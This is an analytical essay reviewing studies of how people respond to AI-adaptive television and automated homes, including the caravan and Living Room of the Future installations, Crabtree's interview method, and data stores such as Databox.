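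User control has the most evidence behind it, though less than the number of remarks suggests. Three of the interviewers' 13 questions began by asking whether participants would like to control something. When one interviewer asked P22M about controlling what AI does with their data, P22M replied "Absolutely, yes", but few people seem likely to say no to that. Control was also on the researchers' agenda from the start, since Lancaster University's description of the project includes "end-user agency and control over data flows" among the things the public would explore. P5M's unprompted condition is better evidence, and so are details that no question suggested, such as the zero base level and the command to forget. They show that some people would consider adaptive media on these terms.

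The researchers also partly prompted the demand for transparency. Pilling and colleagues had built the caravan to explore legibility, agency and negotiability (the ability to change the terms of an arrangement), three principles from research on how people manage their data. Participants had just seen a demonstration of transparency when they asked for more of it, and the receipt that P4M praised was the researchers' own idea.

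The study's design influenced P19B's answer less. P19B said that people often don't understand how something is making a decision, and that with more transparency they would "start to feel more comfortable". The cautious wording is right, because if a television disclosed that it was selling a household's profile to 40 companies, its owners would feel worse for knowing. Crabtree and colleagues accept this and treat transparency as necessary but not sufficient.

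Participants' proposal to make AI an assistant follows fairly directly from their objections about choice and free will, but it in effect rejects the researchers' idea. The researchers had set out to test television in which AI, rather than the viewer, decides how a programme adapts. An AI that makes suggestions and waits for an answer is closer to *Bandersnatch*, or to the voice assistants already on sale. Participants had not tried their own version, and they might find it tiresome to approve a change of music in the middle of a love scene. They had enjoyed the lamps and the fan partly because nobody had to do anything.

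Human oversight has the least direct support. One participant said "There needs to be human oversight somewhere in that", because otherwise people would be taking away their own agency. The interviewers' questions included whether trusting AI always requires human control, and the remark could mean only that viewers should stay in charge. Crabtree and colleagues connect it with a more specific proposal for "trusted groups" that would judge services on people's behalf.

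Participants' comments about companies are nevertheless a good argument for such groups. The couple with the new television can turn off the camera, but they cannot find out whether company A has sold their data to company B, or whether the display is accurate when it shows that nothing is leaving the home. An independent inspector with access to the software and the company's records could check both. Oversight would address the distrust that the other three requirements largely do not, provided that people who see a corporation behind almost everything believed the inspector.

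## How the caravan interviews became findings, and how far they can be trusted

The four requirements came from 178 pages of transcribed conversation, about 67,000 words. Crabtree explained how he read, sorted and condensed this material in *How to Analyse Interviews*, a tutorial for other researchers. Readers can use it to trace a finding back to the remarks it started from, and to see where the team concluded more than those remarks support.

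### From transcripts to topics

Three members of the team worked out the 13 questions at a whiteboard and grouped them by topic into the visit, AI and control. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers needed to correct only the mistakes that obscured what people meant. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 67,000 words is about seven and a half hours of talk, or 30 interviews of 15 minutes. If that estimate is right, many of the 50 participants must have answered in groups of two or three.

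Crabtree sorted the interview material in Microsoft Word. He made headings from the questions, read the transcripts in no particular order and pasted each useful passage under the question it answered. He kept the interviewer's words with the reply so that it would make sense later. As extracts piled up, he grouped those on the same subject under subheadings, such as caution about having the technology at home. Sometimes a new extract showed that two groups were about the same thing, and he merged them.

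He calls each group an endogenous topic, meaning one that participants raise and develop themselves, not a category the analyst brings. He decides which remarks belong together using the "hearer's maxim" of Harvey Sacks, the American sociologist who pioneered the study of conversation. It holds that a listener who can hear two remarks as part of the same collection should do so. Suppose one person says "I unplug the speaker at night" and another, in a different interview, says "I put tape over the camera". Most English speakers would hear both as being about stopping devices from collecting data, though neither remark mentions data.

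Garfinkel called this kind of reasoning the documentary method of interpretation. The analyst treats a remark as evidence of an underlying pattern, then uses that pattern to interpret the next remark. On its own, the tape might suggest a broken camera, but after the remark about the speaker it suggests a concern for privacy. People reason like this whenever they follow a conversation, so Crabtree thinks an analyst needs a good command of the language more than training in social science. An analyst who already has a pattern in mind may too readily hear ambiguous remarks as further examples of it.

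### How "the future is already here" became a finding

Crabtree's worked example starts with P4M and P6M, who answered a question about having smart technology and AI at home by talking about devices they already had. Crabtree reasoned that this might interest other participants too, so from then on he looked for remarks about existing technology in answers to any question.

Crabtree found these remarks under all three groups of questions. P10M, talking about how it felt for an AI to take control, said that people consent to data collection by plugging devices in. P3M, asked about giving AI access to personal devices, replied, "It already has it." When asked whether their devices were under their control, P1M called them "leaky." If Crabtree had left each answer under its question, he would have had separate points about consent, access and ownership, and would have missed that people kept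 returning to one subject. He chose the name "the future is already here" only after collecting the remarks, and writes that another name would have done as well.

The method works well up to this point. Read together, the remarks clearly share a subject, and they are good evidence that people judge adaptive television by their experience of devices they already own.

The next step, concluding that participants accepted a "new social covenant", is weaker. The hearer's maxim can show that two remarks are about the same thing, but not that the speakers agree. "Cats make good pets" and "cats are a menace" would go under the same heading, just as P3M's bargain and the remark about giving up the fight did. Crabtree's procedure has no check for agreement before a topic becomes a statement about what participants think.

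The published study also makes it hard to tell how many people said what. Crabtree and colleagues run remarks from different interviews together, mostly without saying who made them. Three of the most memorable phrases in their passage on data collection are that it happens "a million different ways already", that "everything we do at this point is tracked", and that this is "part of the covenant we have now". In the tutorial, all three are attributed to one participant, P3M. Other participants made similar comments about tracking, but the idea of a covenant may come only from P3M, who said that it was "almost like" one.

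### The difference from thematic analysis

Thematic analysis is the most popular way of analysing interviews in research on how people use computers. The researcher attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of a transcript, combines the codes into themes and then defines each theme. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists whose version researchers cite most, stress that researchers create themes rather than find them in the data. A researcher might code P4M's attempt to forget as avoidance and the remark about giving up the fight as helplessness, then combine the two under digital resignation, the acceptance of data collection one dislikes because resisting seems useless. Digital resignation is a researcher's concept, and Crabtree's method is meant to avoid bringing in such concepts.

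He now distinguishes his method from thematic analysis more firmly than he used to. In the caravan study, he and his colleagues wrote that the two were similar to some extent and that other researchers could use thematic analysis instead. In the tutorial, he says that such methods cannot find the patterns his own does. The methods do differ while he is sorting remarks, because his headings stay close to what people said. But describing those remarks as a "new social covenant" is as much an interpretation as describing them as digital resignation, and it is less accurate for participants who felt they had no choice.

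### Whether the staging caused the fear

The caravan had a voice modelled on HAL, a camera that came out of a cupboard and a false health warning, which were likely to frighten at least some visitors. Crabtree and colleagues reply that they were not trying to disturb anyone, but wanted people to notice things a finished product would hide, such as profiling and face recognition. They argue that if they had hidden these too, visitors would have had only the voice to react to, and the experience would have been too limited to make them question how television works.

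This is a good reason for revealing face recognition, but the team could have done so with a caption instead of a robotic arm. The reply fails on the question of fear because they did not run a calmer version for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the fear came from adaptive media and how much from the way they presented it.

Distrust of companies is less likely to be a product of the staging. One participant raised the possibility that one company might buy another and get its data, though nothing in the session suggested this and the voice had promised that data would stay in the room. Crabtree and colleagues point to workshops that Ipsos, a polling company, ran for the BBC using ordinary scenarios. People there were also uneasy about AI's effect on how reality is represented and wanted human oversight, so some of the concerns raised in the caravan evidently arise without it.

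### What people bring from films

HAL also raises the possibility that visitors were partly reacting to films they knew. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) examine how science fiction affects what people say about AI. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, 30 before ChatGPT came out and 30 after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately to say what they thought would happen.

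Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without a specific prompt, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Stories about machines taking over reach people through jokes and conversation as well as films.

But most of the students did not believe these stories. They thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they tended to expect the worst outcomes only in 100 or 200 years. Still, the films gave them scenarios to describe. They could easily describe a war with robots, but their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, or close to the present, with robots doing the housework and homes that obey spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap. The students interviewed after ChatGPT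 appeared relied more on their own experience of AI and less on films.

People asked to imagine a terrible future with robots are likely to mention *Terminator*, but people interviewed about television would probably bring up films less often. There are no films in the published remarks from the caravan. Still, the Budapest interviews suggest that some of those remarks may describe a frightening future vividly because it is easy to picture, without the speaker expecting it to happen. P16B's fear of a world in which every machine speaks could be of this kind, but the caravan's interviewers had no question that would separate what people imagined from what they expected. The worry about company A and company B is different because companies often buy each other.

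Science fiction can also make people less afraid. A few of the students found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like the plot of a film. The caravan's visitors laughed at the heart disease warning, and they might have worried more if the machine had sounded less like HAL.

### Questions about an AI that was not there

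One of the 13 questions was "Did you understand AI was controlling the experience?" This was a leading question because it presupposed that AI was in control, which was false.

Crabtree responds to the charge of leading people by arguing that a question does not determine what they talk about. He cites Sacks, who observed that speakers take up a topic and turn it into something they can discuss. "The future is already here" is a convincing example, since people were asked about the future and talked about the present. His argument is less convincing on the subject of control, where several participants simply agreed with what the interviewer had suggested.

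Leaving participants with the false assumption is harder to defend. A Wizard of Oz study works only if participants believe the machine is running by itself, so the researchers could hardly tell them about the hidden operators before the interview. But Crabtree and colleagues give no reason for keeping the secret afterwards. Both universities approved the research, but this shows only that other people found it acceptable.

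The team may have had a practical reason for not telling participants that a person had changed the voice. The caravan stood outside a café for two or three days at a time, and visitors who knew could have told people who had yet to go in. The team could have avoided this by writing to participants after the event. P18B, who wanted to know what the machine had seen on their face, might then have shown whether they objected to being watched at all, in which case the unease would have remained, or only to machines that draw conclusions about people.

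### Fifty people and no count

Crabtree and colleagues do not report participants' ages, other demographic details or familiarity with AI, and they do not count how many held each view. They argue that they were not running an experiment with variables to control, and that such categories would not help reveal what people expect of watching television.

*H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (Crabtree, 2024) makes the general case for small samples. Crabtree wrote it after a journal rejected another of his studies, about how practitioners deal with the risks of AI, partly because it had only five interviewees. His main argument again comes from Sacks, who wondered how anthropologists could learn so much about a society from one or two people. Sacks's example was the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who, as Sacks told it, worked out a fairly good grammar of Navajo by talking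 to a single speaker in New York. Sacks reasoned that a child also learns a language from the few people it happens to meet, and can then talk to nearly any other speaker, so the language must be organised so that a small sample is enough.

The argument works for things that everybody in a society has to share. People can watch television together only because they have much the same idea of what watching involves, and a few interviews could reveal that idea. Crabtree and colleagues accept that the argument has limits, and would expect different results in places where people watch in larger groups outside the home. But the argument doesn't work for a taste for adaptive television, which people don't need to share, just as one Navajo speaker could teach a linguist the grammar but not how the Navajo would vote.

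Crabtree (2026) answers seven researchers in *Author's response to commentaries on H is for Human*. Bonnie Nardi had argued that generalising requires a larger and well-chosen sample, and Crabtree replies that even a single case can support a general conclusion. Peter Pirolli had argued that science advances by strenuous doubt. Crabtree replies that reviewers need a specific reason to doubt a finding that is plain in the material.

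Crabtree and colleagues report that "the vast majority" of participants in the caravan study were not inclined to have adaptive media at home. Crabtree's own test of a finding is whether readers can see it in the quoted material. The quotations show that somebody might refuse adaptive television, and why, but a handful of them can't show that most participants felt that way. His test therefore supports what the study reports about people's reasons, but not about how common those reasons were.

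A count of refusals would be useful if the 50 were a random sample. If 45 of them had said no, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 79 to 96 per cent of the population, and even the lower figure would mean that most people would refuse.

But passers-by at a media centre and a digital festival are not a random sample. Suppose 20 of the 50 participants made television for a living and all 20 refused because they did not want software to do their work. Then only 25 of the other 30, or 83 per cent, would have refused, and the rate among the general public might be closer to that. Festival visitors could bias the figure in the opposite direction if they like new technology more than most people do. Nobody can correct for either bias without knowing what participants did for a living.

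A reviewer remarked on how articulate the participants were about technology. Crabtree and colleagues deny that recruitment had anything to do with this and credit their method, which gave people an occasion to talk about things they normally leave unsaid. The caravan may well have helped, but the researchers had parked it among people who make television and people attending a technology festival, and they had no comparison group.

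### Unread transcripts and shared interviews

Crabtree spent several weeks on the analysis but did not work through all the transcripts, and he does not say how many he left out. He argues that an analysis has to be good enough to answer the research question, that other established methods do not require researchers to analyse everything either, and that no description is complete.

He is probably right if the aim is to find the range of views. If he had left out ten people at random, he would have had about a 1 in 8,400 chance of missing a view that five of the 50 shared. The chance of missing a view that only one person held would have been 1 in 5, but a single unusual opinion would not have changed the main findings.

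Crabtree's reply does not justify the phrase "the vast majority", because nobody can say what most of 50 people thought without reading what all of them said. Perhaps a colleague read the rest. He also writes that further topics would not undermine the requirements, which is a prediction about transcripts he had not analysed. A full analysis would take much longer, but someone reading at an ordinary pace could check all 67,000 words for people who disagreed in less than five hours.

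Interviewing people together causes a similar problem. It suits research on television, because people often watch together and discuss a programme afterwards, but it makes some answers depend on others. P18B, for example, began by agreeing with P17B. If all 50 participants had come in pairs and companions always gave the same answer, there would be only 25 independent answers. A refusal rate of 90 per cent would then be consistent with a rate of roughly 72 to 97 per cent in the population.

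Crabtree does not regard this as a weakness, because he treats the whole set of transcripts as one large conversation. When asked how he could do so, given that people in different interviews never heard one another, he replies that they were all responding to the interviewers' questions. That is enough to show that they were discussing the same things, but in a real conversation they could also have answered one another. The participant who thought people had given up the fight, for example, could have told P3M that it did not feel like much of a covenant.

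Crabtree's best answer to these doubts is that the transcripts are public. Both publications give a permanent identifier for them, so anyone can look for remarks he and his colleagues overlooked or count how many participants would refuse to have adaptive media at home. He expects researchers who use other methods to reach different interpretations. The count of refusals should depend much less on the method, although somebody would still have to decide how to classify answers like "not at the moment".

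## The Living Room of the Future: enjoyment in the gallery, reluctance at home

Nobody ran a calmer version of the caravan for comparison. However, four of the same researchers had helped to build a gentler adaptive room five years earlier. The Living Room of the Future opened in May 2018 at FACT, an arts centre in Liverpool. It had no camera on a robotic arm, and its voice did not judge visitors' faces. People called it magical, but many were reluctant to have anything like it at home.

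### The visitors

*The Living Room of the Future* (Sailaja, Colley and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 59 people who visited in 30 groups of up to three during the exhibition's first five days. They included nurses, barmen, gardeners and company directors as well as film-makers and software developers. The exhibition then stayed open for another 15 days and drew more than 2,000 visitors.

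Before going in, participants filled in a short questionnaire. Forty-three said they were concerned about data privacy, 12 answered "maybe" and three said no. Fifty-one owned at least one connected device. With 59 participants in total, at least 35 must have both been concerned about privacy and owned such a device, so their concern had not stopped them from owning one. The questionnaire also meant that everyone had privacy in mind before sitting down on the sofa.

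The published accounts disagree about how people came to be at the installation. According to Sailaja and colleagues, most had not come specifically for it and were looking around the arts centre. But Sailaja (2019) reports in *Understanding the Challenges of Using Personal Data in Media Experiences*, a doctoral thesis covering the same interviews, that most places went to people who had booked online. If so, this sample too may lean towards people keen on technology.

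### What happened in the room

The room was about 3.5 metres square and had a sofa, tables, lamps and a television. When pressure sensors in the cushions detected somebody sitting down, the blind closed, the lighting changed and the film started. Readers in the tables used NFC, the short-range radio in contactless bank cards, to detect when a visitor picked something up. Picking up a book about a building in Sarajevo added footage of the building to the film, a travel card added more footage of an underground journey, and a bottle of water added shots of rain. When a visitor reached for the remote control, a voice from the clock radio asked whether they thought the living room of the future could be controlled with a remote.

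The films were object-based media, made by two people the organisers had chosen through a workshop in Sarajevo. The lamps and a fan changed with the film, as they later did in the caravan, but in Liverpool sensors and software made the changes, with no hidden operators.

A small tablet on the coffee table, called the data monitor, displayed messages about the data the room was collecting. Some were true, such as one telling visitors to enjoy the book they had just picked up. The fictional ones included claims that the monitor had checked the audience's attention and excitement, that somebody was dehydrated, and that dust mites in the room gave them a certain percentage chance of respiratory illness. Sailaja added the fictional messages to provoke people into talking about such data collection.

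When the film ended, an ultraviolet lamp lit up fluorescent markings on the connected objects, and visitors could experiment with these objects during a second, shorter showing. A printer in the coffee table then produced a receipt listing what they had picked up, how often the lights had changed and which of three endings they had seen. It also carried an assurance that the room had shared none of their data and had deleted all of it. The whole visit lasted five to ten minutes.

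### From "magic" to the thought of home

Sailaja and colleagues report that everyone they interviewed found the experience engaging. Alex would use the word "magic" to describe the room to friends, and Sarah said "it was a heartbeat, that room". Lee enjoyed seeing the room turn the colour of a lemon when there was one on the screen, and Alice thought such effects could make a viewer feel like "the star of the film".

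Participants were more reluctant when the conversation turned to having the Living Room of the Future at home. Savinna could see the benefit of something immersive in a cinema, but had doubts about "inviting that into the home environment". Megan also thought it might be interesting in a cinema, but said that at home "I don't need to have that level of immersion". Enjoying it in a gallery is consistent with not wanting it at home, because a gallery visitor can enjoy a surprise for ten minutes and leave, while at home the same sensors would be under the cushions every evening.

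Not everyone became more cautious. Clayton said "I want my living room to be like that", and Peter would have taken the blind. The informal interviews covered people's immediate response, the use of their data and the prospect of living with such a room. The interviewers used the receipt and a diagram of the data flows to start discussion. Some of the caution may therefore have come from talking about data, which people had not had to do while watching the lamps change.

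Readers cannot work out how many people changed their minds. Sailaja and colleagues give no count, and counting the pseudonyms in the thesis is unreliable because some remarks appear twice, nearly word for word, under different names. Martha and Jack, for example, express the same doubt about data.

### Seeing the data but not the reason

Most groups said the monitor showed them that the room was using their data. Picking up the travel card reminded Lesley how much a real one records about its owner's journeys and spending. But Paula complained that the monitor showed what data the room collected and not how the room used it, and she spent much of the visit trying to work out how it did.

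The receipt had the same weakness. Kate read that the data had led to "unique ending C" and said, "That doesn't mean anything to me." Olly pointed out that the group never saw the other endings, so "for all we saw, it could be just scripted". A more useful receipt might show that the group saw rain because somebody picked up the bottle, and what they would have seen otherwise. The caravan visitor who wanted to know what the machine had seen on their face was troubled by the same lack of explanation.

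More explanation during the film could make it worse to watch. Snow found it stressful to wonder whether sitting back had changed the story, and said, "I just want to watch the movie." A detailed receipt at the end would not interrupt anyone, but would come too late for a viewer who wanted to stop the data collection.

The room did not analyse emotions, but Louise thought the monitor had revealed that it did. She was grateful for the monitor because she believed she would not otherwise have known. Her view that people should know when a system analyses their emotions is reasonable, but her confidence in the monitor was misplaced.

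### Snooping and the insurer

Some participants feared that people outside the home would learn their habits. Xavier thought people would behave differently if somebody tracked how often they opened a bottle of wine and broadcast the result. Steve worried that others would know when he got up, went to bed and used the toilet. Kevin imagined a health insurer raising someone's premium because they were "living in a dusty home".

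Kevin's example came partly from the staging. One of the monitor's fictional messages mentioned dust and linked it to illness, but Kevin thought of the insurer himself. He worried less about the film using the data than about somebody later using them for another purpose, in which case even accurate, harmless data about dust could cost him money.

Personalised media could also reveal private information about one member of a household to the others, even if no data left the room. Colley and Crabtree's *Object Based Media, the IoT and Databox*, written before the exhibition opened, gives the example of a husband who stops at the pub on his way home from work three times a week. If a programme used his location data while his family was watching, it could reveal this to them.

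### Who decides what the room does

Jake liked the idea of the room but thought it took away people's autonomy. Today a bored viewer changes the channel, "whereas that system might change it for you". Jake also felt that not following the screen might mean doing something wrong. Karl felt the group was not in control because the screen kept telling them things, for example that they were thirsty. Lynn wanted a living room in which to "get away from it all", without prompts.

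Alex had the opposite impression, that "whoever's in the room controls it". Both views have some basis. Visitors' actions did change the film, but visitors could not choose the change in advance or undo it. The designers had chosen not to make the room work like a giant remote control, so picking up the same object again did nothing. This could feel like magic to people who enjoy surprises, but like a loss of control to people who expect to control a television.

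A few participants did not want to give up automation but wanted an easy way to direct it. Dean wanted the room to draw the blinds and adjust the heating on some evenings, but also to be able to turn the automation off and do these things by hand. George was surprised that the room had no voice assistant, and Ahmed and Amida thought voice control would be a good addition.

### Guests on the sofa

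Controls that suit the owner may do little for anyone else in the room. Julie would not like a neighbour's living room to collect data about her, because "I'm a bystander", meaning someone whose data is collected by a household device that another person owns and controls. Lily suspected, correctly, that there were sensors in the cushions, and thought about sitting on the floor because "the couch suddenly became very suspicious". The participants in Liverpool had agreed to take part in a study, but guests who drop in to watch a film would not expect to sign a consent form first.

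When several people share the room, the system also has to decide how to handle their different preferences. Kelly asked what it would do if one person liked the room much warmer than another, since a temperature halfway between might please neither. Terry asked how it could make the experience good for three people with different needs. A film may have no halfway point, because the couple in a café drama either leave together or do not. Following the owner's preferences would be simpler, but guests might then give up data for a programme that suited somebody else.

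### What the data are worth

Catherine would gladly hand over personal data "if you can give me something in return". Others doubted that a more immersive film was enough. Fille said it was "not worth giving away so much of your private data for just entertainment". Some participants thought the technology would be more valuable in the kitchen, where it could control the stove and warn them about ingredients they were allergic to.

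Donnie explained the imbalance with the example of a clothes shop that asks for an email address to send the receipt. The shop saves paper, but it also gets a record of what each customer buys. Donnie wanted 5p off in exchange and saw no way to ask for it. The amount is tiny, which suggests Donnie objected mainly to having no say in the bargain.

People's willingness to share data also depended on the type of data. Lilly would mind a system finding out her passport or insurance number, but not which objects she picked up or what music she liked. Jack thought sharing data was acceptable if it stayed in the room, but expected it would "inevitably" get out. He would not consider a better film a fair exchange for his data unless he also believed the promise about where the data went.

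### Trust in a common broadcast

Tanya had a different reason for distrust. She trusted broadcasting because she knew that "everyone gets the same as me", and she feared that processing she could not see would undermine that trust. A participant in the caravan wanted to watch the same show as other people to discuss it with them, whereas Tanya was concerned about whether she could rely on what she was watching.

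Her argument is strongest for news, because everyone can examine a shared broadcast for mistakes. If a bulletin seen by a million people wrongly reports that a local factory is closing, someone who works there will probably notice and complain. Fewer people can catch the mistake if software shows it only to the few hundred households it selects as likely to be interested.

A broadcaster's good reputation only partly eased such concerns. Lenny trusted the BBC more than Fox News but still worried that people were moving too fast to think about the ethics. Lewis pointed out that somebody can always hack a company that holds people's data, even one with the best intentions.

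### What Databox can and cannot do

The Living Room's answer to distrust was Databox, a personal data store that runs on a small computer in the home. A personal data store keeps a person's data under that person's control and lets services use them only on set terms. Colley and Crabtree describe the underlying model in steps:

1. A service asks to carry out a particular calculation on the owner's data.
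2. The owner approves or refuses the request.
3. If the owner approves, the system issues a token, a kind of digital permit.
4. The service presents the token, and the store does the calculation and returns only the result.

In the Living Room, Databox could detect that somebody had picked up the bottle and send out only an instruction to play the rain scene. The sensor data stayed on the box, which then deleted them. William said, "I don't mind because it deletes it", and would quite like the room at home on those terms. Sal preferred the box to trusting an outside company. Sailaja reports that most participants were enthusiastic about Databox. They did not suggest relying on the law instead, although the EU's new data protection regulation, the GDPR, was due to take effect that month.

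But the visitors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that control eases distrust, because they had not exercised any control. The room processed everything locally and deleted it afterwards, so visitors had no permissions to set. They read about this on the receipt and heard a researcher explain it in the interview. Some of the researchers had helped to develop Databox, and participants may have been reluctant to criticise it to a member of the team.

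Sailaja and colleagues go too far when they argue that data cannot serve dystopian purposes if they remain on the box. Kevin's insurer could learn whether his home was dusty without seeing his dust readings, because the answer could leave the box with his permission. Kevin could refuse, but the insurer could charge more to anyone who did. Databox therefore protects people much less from companies that can charge them for refusing than from companies that take data without asking.

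It may even make Tanya's problem worse. If each household's box chooses its own version of a bulletin and deletes the data afterwards, outsiders will struggle to establish who saw what. The box could keep a record for inspectors, but a list of what a household watched and why is sensitive personal data.

### Does control ease distrust?

The year before, the same researchers had asked about personalisation in a more ordinary setting. Sailaja, Crabtree and Stenton (2017), in *Challenges of using Personal Data to drive Personalised Electronic Programme Guides*, held four focus groups, two in Manchester and two in Nottingham, with 20 participants in all. They showed participants mock-ups of four programme guides. The first filled automatically with recommendations based on what the user had watched, and the second was a calendar that users filled in themselves. The third kept separate profiles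 for the different groups a person watched with. The fourth used household devices to work out who was watching, in which room and when.

Participants preferred personalised guides to their existing ones, and one wanted suggestions as specific as "70s car chase movies". They were less keen on the calendar, even though it let them decide what went into it. P5 thought it sounded like a lot of work, and P20 saw little gain for the effort compared with automatic recommendations. People may want to be able to overrule a system without wanting to run it themselves.

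They still distrusted the data collection. P20 said, "I'm not ready to give out data just to get better recommendations." P11 said they would be "freaking out" about recordings of their children. In response to the guide that used household devices, P16 imagined watching programmes about terrorism, having a camera detect anger and ending up on a watch list. These participants had seen only mock-ups of a programme guide, so people can distrust such data collection without experiencing a talking room or a robotic arm.

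Participants asked for more transparency and control, and Sailaja and colleagues conclude that providing them would improve trust. But P18 pointed out that even after spending hours on Facebook's privacy settings, "you still have to somehow trust Facebook to actually do it". Participants could not try out a control in the mock-ups and then say whether they trusted the guide more.

A later study, *Human Data Interaction in Data-Driven Media Experiences* (Sailaja, Jones and McAuley, 2021), came closer to testing the idea with a prototype cross-media profiler. The profiler combined personal data from several media services to make broader recommendations, and a personal data store supported it. *Designing for Human Data Interaction in Data-Driven Media Experiences* (2021) describes how the design applied legibility, negotiability and agency, the three principles that the caravan's designers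 also followed. Focus groups preferred the profiler with the store, but still wanted better transparency and control.

The result suggests that a data store makes a data-driven service more acceptable. This is a modest finding, because few people would choose less protection for the same recommendations, and someone can prefer the safer version but still want neither at home. To test whether control overcomes distrust, researchers would need to measure how many people who refused the profiler without a store would accept it with one.

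The BBC developed a similar device, BBC Box, which BBC R&D says could hold copies of a person's data from services such as iPlayer and Spotify and process them without sending them elsewhere. According to BBC News' *Why the BBC does not want to store your data*, its profiler recommended events, holidays and music as well as BBC programmes, and even the BBC could not see the data without the user's permission. BBC Box was an adaptation of Databox. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *The BBC's new personalised data service*, an account of the BBC's later work on personal data stores, lists both Databox and the Living Room as earlier research.

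Research Live (2023) reported on a larger study of a personal data store that included a survey of 1,500 people aged 16 to 55, focus groups and a live trial with BBC and Spotify data. Anna Parker of Savanta, a research company, said that control first attracted the young participants. Once they saw the store, "they really liked being able to see their data come to life" in one place. This enjoyment may help such products spread, because people are more likely to keep using something they enjoy than something that only protects them. However, people who enjoy seeing their listening habits displayed may still not agree to sensors in their sofa.

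Together, the studies suggest that control makes people more willing to consider a service, particularly if the data stay at home and the system deletes them. But the owner of a data store still has to trust the people who write and update its software. That may be an improvement if the alternative is to trust every service separately.

### Comparing the Living Room with the caravan

Crabtree and colleagues describe the caravan as building on and extending the Living Room. Reactions to it seem to have been darker, with more talk of fear and of machines taking over. But the two installations differed in many ways:

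| | Living Room, 2018 | Caravan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An arts centre in Liverpool | Outside cafés in Salford and Bath |
| Interviewees | 59 | 50 |
| Voice | A clock radio that introduced the room and made occasional remarks | A supposed AI, modelled on HAL, that questioned visitors and drew conclusions about them |
| Sensing | Working sensors in the sofa and tables, plus fictional readings on a tablet | A camera on a robotic arm and a fictional face scan |
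| Operation | Mostly automatic | Hidden operators |
| Visitors' part | Picking up objects | Mostly listening and answering |
| After the visit | The room deleted all the data | The AI supposedly kept what it had learned |
| Interview | Informal, about the visit, data and life at home | Thirteen set questions, including several about AI and control |
| In the news | Misuse of Facebook data | ChatGPT |

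Any of these changes, most obviously the face scan, could have made people more uneasy. However, the Living Room also analysed emotions, according to its monitor, and Louise was glad to know. The way the caravan presented the analysis may have mattered more than the idea of it, since a camera moving towards one's face is more alarming than a line of text on a tablet. Another possibility is that the people in Liverpool were less easily frightened.

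The voice is another possible explanation. George, Ahmed and Amida had wanted to talk to the Living Room, which suggests that speech alone was not the problem. But they had in mind a voice that takes instructions, while the caravan's voice told people what they were like. The interview questions also changed. In 2018 the interviewers asked about data, and people talked about snooping and unfair exchange. People talked about AI being in control in 2023, when the interviewers also asked about that.

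Timing may have influenced both sets of answers. The Living Room opened about seven weeks after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of some 50 million Facebook users. By the time of the caravan interviews, AI was the bigger news story. Visitors to an identical room might have expressed different fears in each year.

Even if only the voice, the face scan, the questions and the date had changed, the researchers tried just two of 16 possible combinations. They could have ruled out the date, the place and the interview as explanations by running both installations in the same month and at the same venue, assigning each visitor to one at random and asking everyone the same questions. Separating the effects of the voice and the face scan would have required further versions, such as a caravan with HAL but no camera.

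Reactions to the caravan may not have been much darker than those in Liverpool. Sara, who visited there, found it "a bit scary" that technology could track her drinking water, and Jenny was shocked at the idea of someone else analysing data from her own room. Many visitors to the caravan also enjoyed themselves. There are no counts from either installation, so the evidence for a difference is largely the researchers' summaries of the interviews, and the researchers were more interested in AI by 2023.

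Reluctance to have the technology at home is easier to interpret because it appeared in both places. HAL, face scanning and ChatGPT cannot explain the reluctance in Liverpool, and the focus groups on programme guides expressed similar distrust without entering a special room. However, all three studies drew people's attention to the data collection before asking what they thought of having the technology at home, whereas a shop selling an adaptive television would probably demonstrate the lamps.

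## Homes that act on their own: workshops with ideal and disastrous scenarios

The caravan and the Living Room took over a room for the length of a short film. A system that runs the heating, orders the food and manages the electricity, by contrast, would act all day, often with nobody watching, and its mistakes could cost money. Researchers began asking people about such systems several years before the caravan, and the answers help separate objections that are easy to confuse when only a film's ending is at stake.

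### Energy agents and a learning thermostat

In 2013, Tom Rodden and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a study of software agents, programs that would manage a household's electricity on its behalf. They held four focus groups with 17 people aged 25 to 77, all of whom regularly dealt with their household's energy bill. The system did not exist, so the researchers explained it with an animated whiteboard drawing that began with the electricity supply of the time and ended in a future where agents run it in people's homes.

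Participants had reservations about energy agents, even though they seemed ideal customers because they took little interest in energy and felt they ought to take more. One said of a machine that dictated when to do the washing, "I'd probably break it". Participants also suspected that energy companies wanted the technology in order to charge more at busy times. Some could imagine an agent as an ally that would hold those companies to account, so their views depended largely on whose agent it was, and one asked, "Who's going to own the agent?"

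Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households who already lived with an automatic system, the Nest thermostat. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. The Nest, which went on sale in the United States in 2011, creates a heating and cooling schedule from the temperatures its owners choose. It also saves energy when its motion sensor detects nobody at home.

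Most participants were satisfied with the Nest, largely because it was attractive and they could control it from a phone. Nine said its learning feature remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the feature did not work well. The participants were inclined to like the Nest, since many worked in software and they had chosen a thermostat that cost $249 when an ordinary programmable one cost $30 to $40.

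### Donald's two futures

Both studies influenced *Breaching the Future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019), which reports on two focus groups of about 75 minutes each, with 32 people in all. Twenty were staff at the researchers' university who volunteered for free pizza, and 12 were visitors to the 2016 Mozilla Festival who were interested in the topic. They included designers, IT professionals and academics.

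The groups discussed four stories about Donald, a fictional man who is not very good with technology and whose house runs itself. Each story had an ideal and a disastrous version.

| | Ideal version | Disastrous version |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The house stays comfortable and Donald never has to think about it | Windows open at what seem to Donald to be random times |
| Shopping | The system reorders food that is running out | It buys things Donald does not want, and he slowly loses control of his spending |
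| Energy | The system keeps bills low and helps the environment | Lights and appliances go off while Donald is using them, which puts him in danger |
| Lifestyle | Sensors monitor his habits, and the system gives advice and adjusts things such as humidity | The system sends his car away for recycling |

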